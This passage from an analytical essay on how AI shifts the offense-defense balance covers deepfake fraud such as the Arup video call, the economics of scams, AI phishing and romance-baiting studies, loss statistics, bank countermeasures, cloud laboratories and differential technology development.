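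Simon and Altay describe an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people were good at spotting false news but too skeptical of true news. General warnings about deepfakes could therefore do harm if they make people doubt everything equally.

Records of origin could help an honest person prove that a video is real, but a missing record means little until most cameras and platforms support them. Suppose there are 100 genuine videos and 100 fakes, and no fake carries a valid record from a camera. If 5% of the genuine videos have one, a video without a record still has about a 49% chance of being real. If 95% have one, that chance falls to about 5%. A politician could then no longer dismiss most genuine videos as fake, but a witness who had filmed a real crime on an old phone would find it much harder to convince anyone.

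## Financial fraud, from the Arup video call to automated scams

AI helps fraudsters much more with convincing people than with moving money. A fake video call can cost a company millions if it convinces one employee who can make payments, whereas a fake video can reach 850,000 people without changing an election. The fraudster then needs an account to receive the money and a way to spend it before a bank takes it back.

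### The Arup video call

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a phishing message from someone posing as the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee was suspicious at first, according to Fortune (2024), but seemed reassured by a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Business Insider India reports that the fraudsters had faked everyone else on the call using public video and audio. The employee sent HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) in 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after checking with the company.

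The fraudsters needed to know who ran Arup's finances, what those people looked and sounded like, and which employee could send money. Most of this information was probably public. According to MyJoyOnline, Arup said its internal systems were not compromised, so this was not a software break-in like the PaperCut campaign.

They also needed trust, which the first message had not won. An impostor could always copy a name and a writing style, but a meeting full of familiar faces used to be good evidence that a request was real. The fraudsters used AI to fake such a meeting from public recordings.

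Finally, the fraudsters needed accounts to receive the money. Without them, even a better fake would not have helped. The five accounts they used received about $5 million each on average. No bank stopped the transfers in time, and all 15 had gone through by the time the police heard of the case on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

The South China Morning Post reports that Hong Kong police had never seen a fake video conference of this kind before. The case shows that the method can work, but not how often, because companies rarely publicise failed attempts.

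### The cost of people who never pay

Most scammers pursue large numbers of ordinary people and can't tell in advance who will pay. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley points out that each person who answers a scam email takes up a lot of the scammer's time. The hours spent on people who will never pay can be worth more than the money taken from the few who do.

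If a share *d* of people would pay an amount *V*, and each conversation costs *C*, then talking to everyone is profitable only if

*d* × *V* > *C*.

If one scam conversation in 1,000 yields $2,000, each conversation brings in $2 on average. A scammer who pays workers $5 per conversation therefore loses an average of $3 on each, while one who uses AI at $0.10 makes $1.90. To break even, the first scammer needs one person in 400 to pay, while the second needs only one in 20,000. Scammers who use AI can therefore profit from groups of people who were not worth approaching when each conversation cost $5.

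This also explains the title of Herley's paper. A far-fetched story about a Nigerian fortune puts off almost everyone, so the few who reply are unusually likely to pay. If one in 100 of them does, each conversation is worth $20 on average, and even the $5 worker makes a profit. A scammer with cheap AI needs this filter less. A believable story attracts more people who will drop out later, but talking to each of them now costs only ten cents, and the story also fools some people who would have laughed at the old email.

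Scammers can also choose their targets by signs such as job or neighborhood. In one of Herley's examples, the scammer is fairly good at this and would rank a random payer above a random non-payer 90% of the time. When conversations are very expensive relative to the takings, the scammer can profitably pursue so few people that only 0.19% of those who would pay are reached. Cutting the cost of conversations to a tenth raises that to 5.18%, about 27 times as many victims. The exact figures depend on how well the scammer can tell payers from non-payers, but the number of victims can grow by a much larger factor than the cost falls.

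### Phishing emails that AI writes

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested how well AI could do the early part of this work in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and sent each a phishing email with a harmless link.

| Email | Share who clicked |
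|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, slightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched, written and sent by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so one click changed a group's result by about four percentage points. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, offering research jobs, while the AI wrote a different email for each person. The experts' email suited students and researchers but would probably have done worse with a more varied public.

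The difference in cost is clearer than the difference in skill. The researchers took about 34 minutes to research a target and write a personal email by hand. The AI did both for about four cents, and its research was accurate and useful for 88% of the participants.

To estimate profits, Heiding and colleagues assumed that 2.35% of clicks on phishing emails lead to a successful theft, which is the typical rate at which clicks lead to sales in legitimate marketing. They also assumed that each success earns $136, so each AI email would bring in about $1.70. But nobody knows whether phishing clicks convert at the marketing rate, and the estimate leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, the step Herley thought hardest to automate.

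The same study tested AI as a defense. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, detected 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a model that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten would still have about a 15% chance of flagging none of the 18. At that rate, an office that receives thousands of legitimate emails a day would get hundreds of false warnings and soon stop reading them.

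### A week of conversation with AI

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer befriends or courts someone online for weeks and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these operations. Most were trafficking victims whom gangs in Southeast Asia had forced to work. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found targets and built trust with them by text message. Senior staff took over when it was time to ask for money.

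The researchers then tested whether AI could build trust. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, but one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about ten people) and the human partners 18% (about four). Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more than the human partners, and one found its company "almost addictive".

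The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better. The human and AI partners also recommended different apps, and another ten people left before the study ended. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. The trial is decent evidence that AI can win a stranger's trust over a week, but weak evidence about how much money it could take.

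Gangs were already using AI as an assistant. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward said they used ChatGPT every day, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. They said trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI, so $5 a conversation is too high a figure for a gang that uses forced labor. They also thought the final request for money was too important to leave to a machine.

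Falling AI prices weaken the first of these reasons. Gangs have another motive to switch, because police can find and raid a compound full of captive workers. A gang that ran its conversations on rented computers would need far fewer people and buildings.

### What the loss figures can show

People reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26% more than the year before. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) separately counts complaints that mention AI for the first time. Losses in those complaints came to $893 million, or about 4% of the total.

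| Type of fraud | Losses in 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $4,570 million | $6,571 million | $8,649 million | $632 million |
| Business email compromise | $2,947 million | $2,770 million | $3,047 million | $30 million |
| Romance and false relatives | $653 million | $672 million | $929 million | $19 million |
| Government impersonation | $394 million | $406 million | $798 million | $7 million |

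The AI figure is a poor measure of AI's effect on fraud. As PPC Land notes, it covers only schemes in which the complaint mentions AI, and the FBI itself thinks that many victims don't realise AI was involved. But counting every loss in which AI played a part would exaggerate its effect. If most romance-baiting gangs now draft their messages with ChatGPT, that count would include billions of dollars, yet these gangs were already stealing billions before they had ChatGPT. There is also no figure from earlier years for comparison.

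Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment, rose only 3% between 2023 and 2025, even though cheap AI writing and voice cloning spread during those years. Investment fraud rose 89% over the same period. Part of the difference may be that companies can require a second person to approve a payment, whereas someone investing their own savings usually decides alone. A rise in the price of cryptocurrency would also have attracted more people to fake investments.

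Britain shows a similar split. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade association, puts total payment fraud in 2025 at £1.28 billion, up 4%. Losses to criminals posing as company bosses fell to a record low, while investment and romance scams reached record highs. Payment Expert (2026) reports that authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which the victim makes the transfer, rose 19% to £576 million. Fraud that the account holder did not authorise, mostly card fraud, fell 5% to £703 million.

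According to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*, UK Finance links the rise in APP fraud to AI, which it says has made it easier for criminals to get started. That is plausible, but the British figures sort losses by type of scam and payment, not by the tools criminals used. Neither country's data show how much lower losses would have been without AI.

### What still limits a fraudster

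Criminals need somewhere to send stolen money, and they often use "money mules", people who let it pass through their bank accounts, sometimes unknowingly. British banks disrupted 12,438 mules in 2025.

A gang with plenty of AI can still run short of bank accounts. If each account takes in $20,000 before the bank closes it, and the gang can obtain ten accounts a month, it can steal at most $200,000 a month. At $2,000 per victim, that is 100 victims. If one person in 1,000 pays, the gang needs 100,000 conversations, which cost $10,000 at ten cents each with AI. After that, the supply of accounts limits the gang, and more conversations bring in nothing unless it finds richer victims.

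AI can loosen this limit too. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, the security companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin warn that criminals use deepfakes to get past the identity checks for new accounts. Cryptocurrency loosens the limit further, because a victim can send it straight to the gang without a mule. Cryptocurrency was involved in $11.4 billion of the losses reported to the FBI, more than half the total. A gang must still turn it into ordinary money, but that doesn't seem to be a severe obstacle. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that more than $75 billion passed through scam-linked accounts in four years.

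Scammers also compete for victims' attention. BioCatch counted 62% more scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025, while national APP losses rose 19%. If the two figures were comparable, the average attempt would have earned about a quarter less. But the figures cover different institutions and BioCatch sells fraud detection, so this is only weak evidence. If people received so many approaches that only one conversation in 30,000 yielded $2,000, each conversation would be worth about seven cents, and scammers would lose money even if using AI cost them only ten cents per conversation. By then, people would probably be ignoring many legitimate messages as well.

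### Watching payments across many customers

A victim sees one payment, but a bank sees millions and can notice when several strangers start paying the same new account. Finding such patterns is mainly an information problem, so better and cheaper AI helps the bank directly.

Much of the benefit would come from fewer false alarms. Out of a million payments, 100 might be fraudulent. If the bank's software catches 90 of them but also flags 0.5% of the honest payments, staff have about 5,000 false alarms to check. If better software flags only 0.05%, they have about 500, and might have time to call every customer involved.

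Banks gain even more when they tell one another what they find. In March 2025 the FBI asked a bank to freeze an account to which a home buyer in Missouri had been tricked into sending more than $1.3 million. A month later a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account from the earlier warning and alerted the sender's bank, which recalled the money. The useful information was a single account number, and finding it did not require an advanced model.

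Bono's model of cyberattacks supports this kind of sharing, but the British results are modest so far. UK Finance's members shared more than 929,000 intelligence records in 2025 and link them to £4.9 million in savings, or about £5 a record. Such savings are hard to trace, so the true benefit may be larger.

Software alone can't stop the fraud when the customer insists on paying. Scammers coach victims to dismiss the bank's warnings, and the victim does own the account. The bank then needs permission to refuse or delay the payment, and staff who will use it.

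### Delays and calls to a known number

Delaying a payment gives the bank or the victim time to discover the fraud. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

American victims have a better chance of getting their money back if they report a transfer quickly, because the FBI can ask the receiving bank to freeze it. In 2025 the FBI did this in 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. The frozen money was only about 3% of all losses reported that year, partly because most victims find out too late or have paid in ways that are hard to reverse.

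A delay of a few days works well against frauds like the one at Arup, where one phone call reveals the truth. It helps less against romance-baiting scams. The FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and 78% did not know they were being cheated. They would have waited three days and then confirmed the payment. A warning helped them more than a delay would have, and the FBI estimates that its warnings saved them $226 million. AI could help investigators find such victims sooner. Delays also inconvenience honest customers, since most of the payments a bank holds up may be legitimate, such as the deposit on a house.

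A company can protect itself from the kind of fraud that hit Arup by calling the person who appears to have requested the money, using a number from its own records. Which?, a British consumer group, advises people to check requests through contact details they already trust. This works even if the imitation is perfect, because copying a chief financial officer's face and voice doesn't let a fraudster answer that officer's phone. Calling a number from the suspicious message is useless, since the fraudster may answer it.

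The call takes a few minutes, and cheaper AI hardly changes how long it takes or how useful it is. The difficulty is institutional, because the rule has to apply to every large payment, including urgent and secret ones, and junior staff must be able to check on a senior manager without fear of annoying them. Losses to fake bosses fell to a record low, which UK Finance credits to the industry's spending on prevention and to better public awareness, but its figures can't show how much of the fall came from calls like these.

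### Making banks repay victims

On 7 October 2024 Britain began requiring banks and other payment firms to repay most victims of APP fraud, up to £85,000 a claim. The rule covers individuals, small businesses and small charities that send money between British accounts through Faster Payments, the country's instant transfer system. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money share the cost equally.

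Making the receiving bank pay a share of the refunds gives it a financial reason to close mules' accounts. Suppose a bank could spend £1 million on closing accounts that would otherwise receive £3 million of stolen money. It gains nothing from doing so if other banks and their customers bear the loss, but if it has to pay half the refunds, it saves £1.5 million in refunds.

In the rule's first 18 months, victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money they lost in cases that the rule covers, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). UK Finance, which counts cases differently, put the figure for 2024 at 61%. In a survey by the Payment Systems Regulator (2025), about half of the victims who had not got their money back had never asked for it, mostly because they didn't know they could.

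Critics of such rules worry that people will take less care if they expect a refund. The regulator sees no sign that people have become significantly less cautious. Banks rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had been too careless, but this is weak evidence, since a customer can become somewhat less careful without giving the bank grounds for refusal. The number of claims is more informative, and it has been steady after an initial rise.

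An independent review found that the regulator's policies on APP fraud reduced losses by £73 million in their first year and did more good than harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). The policies also include publishing how well each firm handles fraud, so refunds may not account for the whole reduction. The 19% rise in APP losses in 2025 doesn't necessarily contradict the review, because UK Finance's total can include international transfers and other payments outside the rule. Some criminals may have moved to those payments.

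UK Finance objects that repaying victims doesn't stop the fraud, since the gangs keep the money. It wants technology and telephone companies to share the cost, because 66% of APP cases begin online and another 17% by phone or text. Banks would benefit from this, but the reasoning is the same as for the receiving bank. In one trial, a large platform detected 30% more fraudulent advertisements when it used the banks' intelligence. AI could make such screening cheaper, but a platform that earns money from advertisements and doesn't have to repay victims has less reason to pay for it.

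## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Most of the defenses in these cases, such as screening scam advertisements, depend on something that AI doesn't supply. The limits on attackers vary more from case to case. The table splits a field into parts when AI affects one part much more than another.

| Case | What limits the attacker | What limits the defender | What AI speeds up now | Evidence |
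|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known software flaws | Follow-up work after a break-in, number of exposed machines | Testing, permission to restart machines, staff | The attack | Strong that it happens, weaker on how often |
| Unknown software flaws | Hours of searching | Checking and repairing what searchers find | Searching by both sides, repairs much less | Moderate, because attackers hide what they find |
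| Biological attack by beginners | Good advice, then a long series of laboratory steps | Vaccine trials, manufacturing, stocks of equipment | Planning, and laboratory work slightly if at all | Moderate: two trials, few people who finished |
| Biological attack by trained scientists | Laboratory time, failed experiments | The same | Planning and writing | Weak: a few cases with no comparison |
| Orders for dangerous DNA | Finding a supplier that will sell | Getting every supplier to screen | Both sides | Moderate: realistic software tests, but untested proteins |
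| Chemical attack | Ingredients, large-scale production, spreading the agent | Antidotes, protective suits, trained crews | Planning, which matters most for small attacks | Weak: knowledge tests, and history from before capable AI |
| Disinformation | Voters' attention | Reach, trust, slow approval of corrections | Making content, persuading people who listen | Strong on opinions in experiments, weak on votes |
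| Fraud: persuading victims | Hours of conversation | Victims' trust in the scammer, company payment rules | The attack | Moderate: small trials, loss figures that don't isolate AI |
| Fraud: moving the money | Bank accounts | Authority to delay payments, sharing between banks | Both sides | Weak |

AI has clearly sped up a whole attack in only one case, the exploitation of known software flaws, and has probably done so in another, the persuasion of fraud victims. In both, the attacker needs little besides thinking time, while the defence depends on thousands of separate people or organisations changing what they do. In the biological and chemical cases, AI speeds up the planning, but the attacker then has to work with physical materials.

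Corsi and colleagues expect AI to generally help offense more than defense, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. The defenders' column mostly supports this, since nearly every entry involves getting other people to act. DNA screening is an exception, because a few software makers can improve screening for many suppliers at once.

The harms that grow fastest may not be the ones that matter most. Suppose AI raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000. That would add 100 deaths a year on average, but the change would probably not show up in yearly death counts for centuries.

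### When cheap information favors defense

Easier searching helps defenders most if they can eventually find all the flaws, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's scaling model. The file-transfer program curl may be near that point, since most of the AI reports its maintainer had examined were false alarms or minor. Defenders against disinformation can't reach such a point, because rebutting old stories doesn't rebut a new one, such as the video about James Talarico.

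The fix should also be easy to copy, like an update to DNA screening software and unlike a respirator. PaperCut's patch falls in between because it took almost no effort to copy, but each customer still had to install it. Copying helps most when the fix also installs automatically, as many browser updates do.

Defenders also do better if they control the system under attack or see more of it than the attacker does. Anthropic repaired its own systems much faster than volunteers repaired the open-source programs it had searched. An election official has neither advantage against a false video on X, because the company controls the posts and can best see which accounts are spreading them. Seeing an attack helps less if the defender doesn't control the system. A bank may recognise a scammer's account and still struggle to stop a customer who insists on paying.

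The last condition is that the attacker still needs something scarce that the defender can watch or withhold. A chemical attacker needs ingredients that governments control, but the PaperCut attacker needed only an internet connection and a model that anyone can download. Fraudsters who take cryptocurrency have partly escaped this kind of control.

In the cost-share calculation, information makes up a larger share of the defender's costs when a fix copies itself or the defender controls the system, and a smaller share of the attacker's costs when an ingredient is scarce. Few real defenses meet all four conditions. DNA screening comes close, but designers can keep producing new variants of a protein, and nobody can yet make every supplier in the world take part.

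These conditions come from the same cases they explain, so their fit with those cases is weak evidence for them. Examples from other fields are a better test.

### When published knowledge helps attackers more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. Publication helps attackers little if they would have discovered the result themselves or learned it from one another, if they can't understand it, or if using it takes much more than the paper contains. The attackers who gain most are therefore in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it.

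Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a discovery. If 700 of them couldn't use the paper and 50 would make the discovery anyway, publication helps the other 250. If the researchers also release a working tool that 500 of the 700 can use, the paper and tool together help 750.

AI can move both edges of this zone. Less skilled attackers can use a paper once a model turns it into a working tool, and more skilled attackers no longer need the paper if a model can make the discovery itself. For software flaws, the first effect seems larger so far, since Google suspects that most of the growth in exploitation in 2026 came from already disclosed flaws.

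Researchers sometimes defend publishing a result by saying that another group will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise each group can excuse itself by pointing to the others.

Defenders gain from publication if they didn't already know of the danger and can use the research, and if publication leads more people to work on a solution. An effective solution also has to exist, and defenders have to be able to distribute it at a reasonable cost. Disclosing software flaws often meets these conditions. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also find many flaws on their own, so secrecy offers less protection.

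Other fields do worse, for reasons that match the conditions above. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of apartment buildings, offices and hotels. This warned the owners, but they couldn't copy the fix because someone had to change the locks by hand. Drones can approach an oil plant along more paths than its guards can find and block. There is no good defense against nuclear weapons, and Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Few countries have nuclear weapons, partly because enriched uranium is hard to make, which suggests that one scarce input can hold back an attack even when the defender has almost no other protection.

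Shevlane and Dafoe wrote in response to a dispute about GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Teams that published similar models borrowed their arguments from computer security. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, argued that researchers needed access to such tools to guard against their misuse. One of two students who copied GPT-2 objected that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month.

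Shevlane and Dafoe warn that this comparison can mislead, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In a 2019 fraud, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and can't be patched by a programmer. Detecting fakes may not solve the problem either. The developers of Grover, a model that wrote fake news, found that the articles that got past their detector were harder to detect afterwards. Checking every telephone call for fake voices could also involve surveillance and cause many false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that a significant fraction of AI publications would do more harm than good to security.

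Later events support only part of this warning. Romance scams exploit habits that are hard to change, but a company can protect itself from someone impersonating a boss by requiring staff to call back. The PaperCut break-ins make disclosing software vulnerabilities look less safe than it did in 2020, so the lessons drawn from that practice may need revising even for software.

### Whether the balance changes at all

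Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that new technology shifts the balance much. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, with no noticeable change in biological attacks. The share of people who died in war showed almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, although armies went from swords to airstrikes.

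Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers are also defenders. An invading army has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers, so a technology that makes attack or defense easier may not change who wins. Tabarrok expects AI to change the world a great deal, but not by letting small terrorist groups destroy countries.

Some recent figures fit this view. For example, the number of software flaws that attackers exploit soon after publication has stayed steady, and American losses to business email compromise have grown slowly.

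The war figures are weaker evidence than they look. Ben Stewart, replying to Tabarrok on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that castles favored defenders until cannon made them obsolete. O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, adds that deaths don't measure the balance. Strong defenses can make wars longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. Harm can also stay steady while defense gets more expensive, as when burglars get better tools and every household buys better locks.

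O'Keefe is more concerned with the worst cases. Wars that killed more than 100 in every 100,000 people appear in the data only after 1600. One reader replied that earlier wars could be just as destructive where they happened. By that reader's figure, the English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the population, but it barely affected the world total. O'Keefe's stronger point is that a society destroyed while its enemy briefly has the advantage does not benefit if the balance later returns to normal. O'Keefe was thinking of an AI that seizes power from humans, but the same is true of the victims of a pandemic.

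Tabarrok's explanation also fits states better than lone attackers. Wei Dai objects in the same forum discussion that someone who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon isn't also a defender. Another reader, gwern, notes that past deaths are no evidence about weapons that governments could have built but chose not to. Chris Said doubts that defenders could match each new virus with a vaccine, because hundreds of new viruses might require hundreds of vaccines. People would then have to rely on isolation or cleaning the air.

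A long period of stability can also end suddenly if part of the defense takes a fixed time, a possibility the forum user finm raises without being convinced of it. For example, a firm that took ten days to install software updates was fairly safe until attackers could write exploits in hours, and its earlier record would have given no warning.

Tabarrok's evidence is therefore most useful for frequent, survivable harms such as fraud and ordinary hacking, where defenders learn from each attack. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt. 1* argues that societies usually make technologies safe by releasing early versions and correcting what goes wrong. They can't rely on this method if the first serious mistake could be catastrophic.

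### How many people want to cause great harm

Biological attacks may be rare partly because few people want to carry them out. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* draws on interviews with biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience. They say biological weapons are hard to make and also work badly as weapons. An attacker can't aim a contagious virus or control when it spreads, and vaccinating one's own side would reveal the plan. Guns, bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks serve almost any purpose better. AI also makes attacks by these other means easier to plan, so it may not make biological weapons any more attractive by comparison.

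Aum Shinrikyo only partly fits this account. It did its worst damage with sarin, but it also spent years on biological weapons. A group that wants mass death for its own sake may not care that a virus is hard to control.

A rare motive gives less protection when more people have the ability. Two experts estimated for Olvera how many people at American universities could misuse the genetic code of viruses. Matt Sharkey of RAND put the number at 6,000 to 10,000, and Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network put it at 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard one laboratory step is and whether colleagues would notice someone working in the lab at night.

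Suppose that one person in a million wants to cause a pandemic. If 70 people have the ability, the chance that at least one of them wants to is about 0.007%. If 10,000 have it, the chance is about 1%. If AI and automation gave ten million people the ability, about ten of them would want to use it. Lack of motive could therefore be the main thing preventing a deliberate pandemic today but not be enough to prevent one later, even if people became no more violent.

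This calculation assumes that trained people are as likely as anyone else to want a pandemic. They may be less likely, but some dangerous people do get trained. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although a later scientific review found the laboratory evidence alone inconclusive.

Lack of motive limits fraud and most hacking much less, because both can make money. A failed attempt also does the criminal little harm. If an AI agent fails to enter one server, the criminal using it can try the next, whereas a government that loses a war may fall.

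### Laboratories for hire

Hired laboratories could loosen the physical limit on a biological or chemical attack, because the customer doesn't need the equipment or the manual skill. They include cloud laboratories, where robots do most of the work, and contract research organisations, where people do it.

Few outsiders can use a cloud laboratory yet. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, an essay from March 2026, says that most of the 15 RAND counted seem to be companies' internal facilities. It names three main services open to scientists and startups: Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo Bioworks. Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Customers also have to adapt each experiment to the provider's machines and software, usually with help from its staff.

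Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) opened its service that month, with more than 70 instruments that customers can use through a web browser. LabCritics' *Ginkgo Bioworks Takes a Step Closer to Experiments-as-a-Service with AI Integration* reports that customers could order only three approved procedures, one of which makes pictures out of bacteria. Ginkgo accepted no outside samples and sent back only data, so an attacker might learn something useful from such a service but couldn't receive a pathogen from it. This protection may not last, because Ginkgo hopes eventually to offer almost any experiment now done at a laboratory bench. In August Ginkgo was also planning automated laboratories with remote access at universities, including Northwestern.

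AI is already making it easier to program laboratory machines. The tasks in *ABC-Bench* (2026) include writing instructions for a robot that handles liquids, and AI agents matched or exceeded a sample of human experts on the test. Such a robot costs about $16,000, according to the essay on cloud laboratories, but it does only some of the work, and its owner still needs to understand biology.

Automating a whole project is harder. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) found that people had carried out the physical experiments behind the best-known discoveries by teams of AI agents. As of July, no system had made a new discovery and confirmed it in the laboratory without human help. An attacker would not need to meet that standard, because copying a known procedure requires no discovery. But AutoDNA, the AI-run laboratory at Shanghai Jiao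 Tong University that Turner describes, had demonstrated work only with DNA and similar molecules, not with living cells.

Cloud laboratories work best for procedures that combine standard operations, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). The essay on cloud laboratories makes a similar point and describes contract research organisations as the larger concern for much dangerous work, because their staff can handle unusual requests.

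An attacker who hires a laboratory faces an obstacle that one with a private laboratory doesn't, because someone else can refuse the job. A cloud laboratory's staff will ask what an experiment is for. But these checks depend heavily on the provider. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues say that existing policy doesn't address the risk from combining capable AI with laboratories that people can use remotely. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2025) warned that criminals or foreign buyers might target cloud laboratories, and that awareness of this risk varied widely among these laboratories.

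Technical checks don't necessarily detect misuse. AutoDNA first tests its instructions in a simulation, which can catch a mistake such as taking a measurement before the sample is in the machine, but a dangerous experiment without mistakes would pass. Turner reports that Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, told *Nature* the laboratory would need further safeguards, including explicit human approval and a way to pause experiments.

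The essay on cloud laboratories proposes screening both the DNA and the planned procedure, verifying customers, and applying the same rules at all providers so that a refused customer can't go elsewhere. An attacker could still divide the work so that each laboratory saw only a harmless-looking part. The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, wants DNA suppliers to look for split orders, and laboratories would need a similar way to compare requests. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) also warns that customers may turn to unregulated machines outside the main laboratories.

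AI also makes a false identity easier to maintain, because it can write a plausible research proposal and imitate a professor on a video call. A laboratory can protect itself much as a finance department can, by calling the university on a number it found independently and asking whether the professor placed the order.

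## Which protective technologies to develop first

A laboratory can start calling professors' universities tomorrow, but building a stock of respirators or developing a vaccine for a whole family of viruses takes years. Governments, companies and charities that pay for protection therefore have to decide what to start first.

### Differential technology development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technology completion conjecture is that if research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. If it is true, a ban on a dangerous technology only delays it, but people may still be able to change the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives vaccines as an example. People could perhaps have invented them before long sea voyages began, and the Americas might then have escaped the epidemics that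 European ships brought.

Bostrom used the term "differential technological development" for trying to influence the order in which technologies are developed, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the idea widely known. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022), published in final form in 2024 as *Risk-sensitive innovation*, examines when governments and research funders could use this approach. It suggests delaying technologies that increase a risk and speeding up safety, defensive and substitute technologies that reduce it.

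A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology, like the locks that the United States began putting on its nuclear weapons in the 1960s to prevent unauthorised use. A defensive technology reduces the harm without changing the dangerous technology, like a seat belt. A substitute does the same job with less risk, like a solar panel in place of a coal power station. In biology, examples of the three might be, in order, an AI model that refuses to help design a virus, a respirator, and the harmless virus that Active Site's beginners used instead of a dangerous one.

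Such technologies still depend on the people who use them. According to Sandberg, the American military resented the locks on its nuclear weapons, was slow to introduce them, and may have set the codes to all zeros.

Solar power shows that people can deliberately speed up a useful technology. They kept investing in it while it was too expensive to compete, and the price of a panel fell by about 20% each time total shipments doubled. The Manhattan Project and the Moon landings are more famous examples, but Sandberg considers them poor models because each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

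### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related program in 2023 called defensive acceleration, or "d/acc". Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, explains that he wants faster technological progress in general, but especially in tools that help people defend themselves without giving more power to a central authority. He divides these tools into four areas:

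- **Physical defense**, such as solar panels and batteries that keep a town running when the grid fails.
- **Biological defense**, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks.
- **Cyber defense**, such as software and encryption that are harder to break.
- **Information defense**, such as Community Notes, and prediction markets where people bet on future events.

Buterin illustrates the program with a story set in 2042. A day after scientists identify a new virus, people can download an update that lets their pocket air testers recognise it. Buildings already filter their air heavily, and when a test is positive, enough people wear masks or stay at home to end the outbreak within two months. The response can start within a day only because people bought the testers and filters years earlier.

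Buterin differs from Bostrom and Sandbrink in his condition about central authority. The condition rules out permanent mass surveillance, even though surveillance might prevent some attacks, because the people in charge can be dangerous too. It also partly conflicts with DNA screening, one of the more promising defenses, because screening works best if governments require every supplier to check its customers.

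### Matching the work to the limit

Buterin's four areas don't show how early to start work on each technology, because technologies in the same area can take different amounts of time to supply. Biological defense, for example, includes both screening software, which suppliers can update quickly, and respirators, which factories have to make.

AI can't do much to speed up a defense that depends mainly on factories and stocks, so work on building them has to start before an attack. Early orders may also lower prices. If reusable respirators followed the same pattern as solar panels, a government whose orders doubled total production five times would pay about a third as much for the last respirators as for the first. The price would probably fall less than that, because respirators are a simpler and more mature product.

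If a defense is information-limited, the main task is to get good tools to defenders before attackers have equivalents. Early access programs like Project Glasswing try to do this. Sandberg's clearest example is encryption. A powerful enough quantum computer could break most of today's encryption, and cryptographers designed replacements before anyone had built such a machine. Organisations still have to install them, and a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them once such a computer exists.

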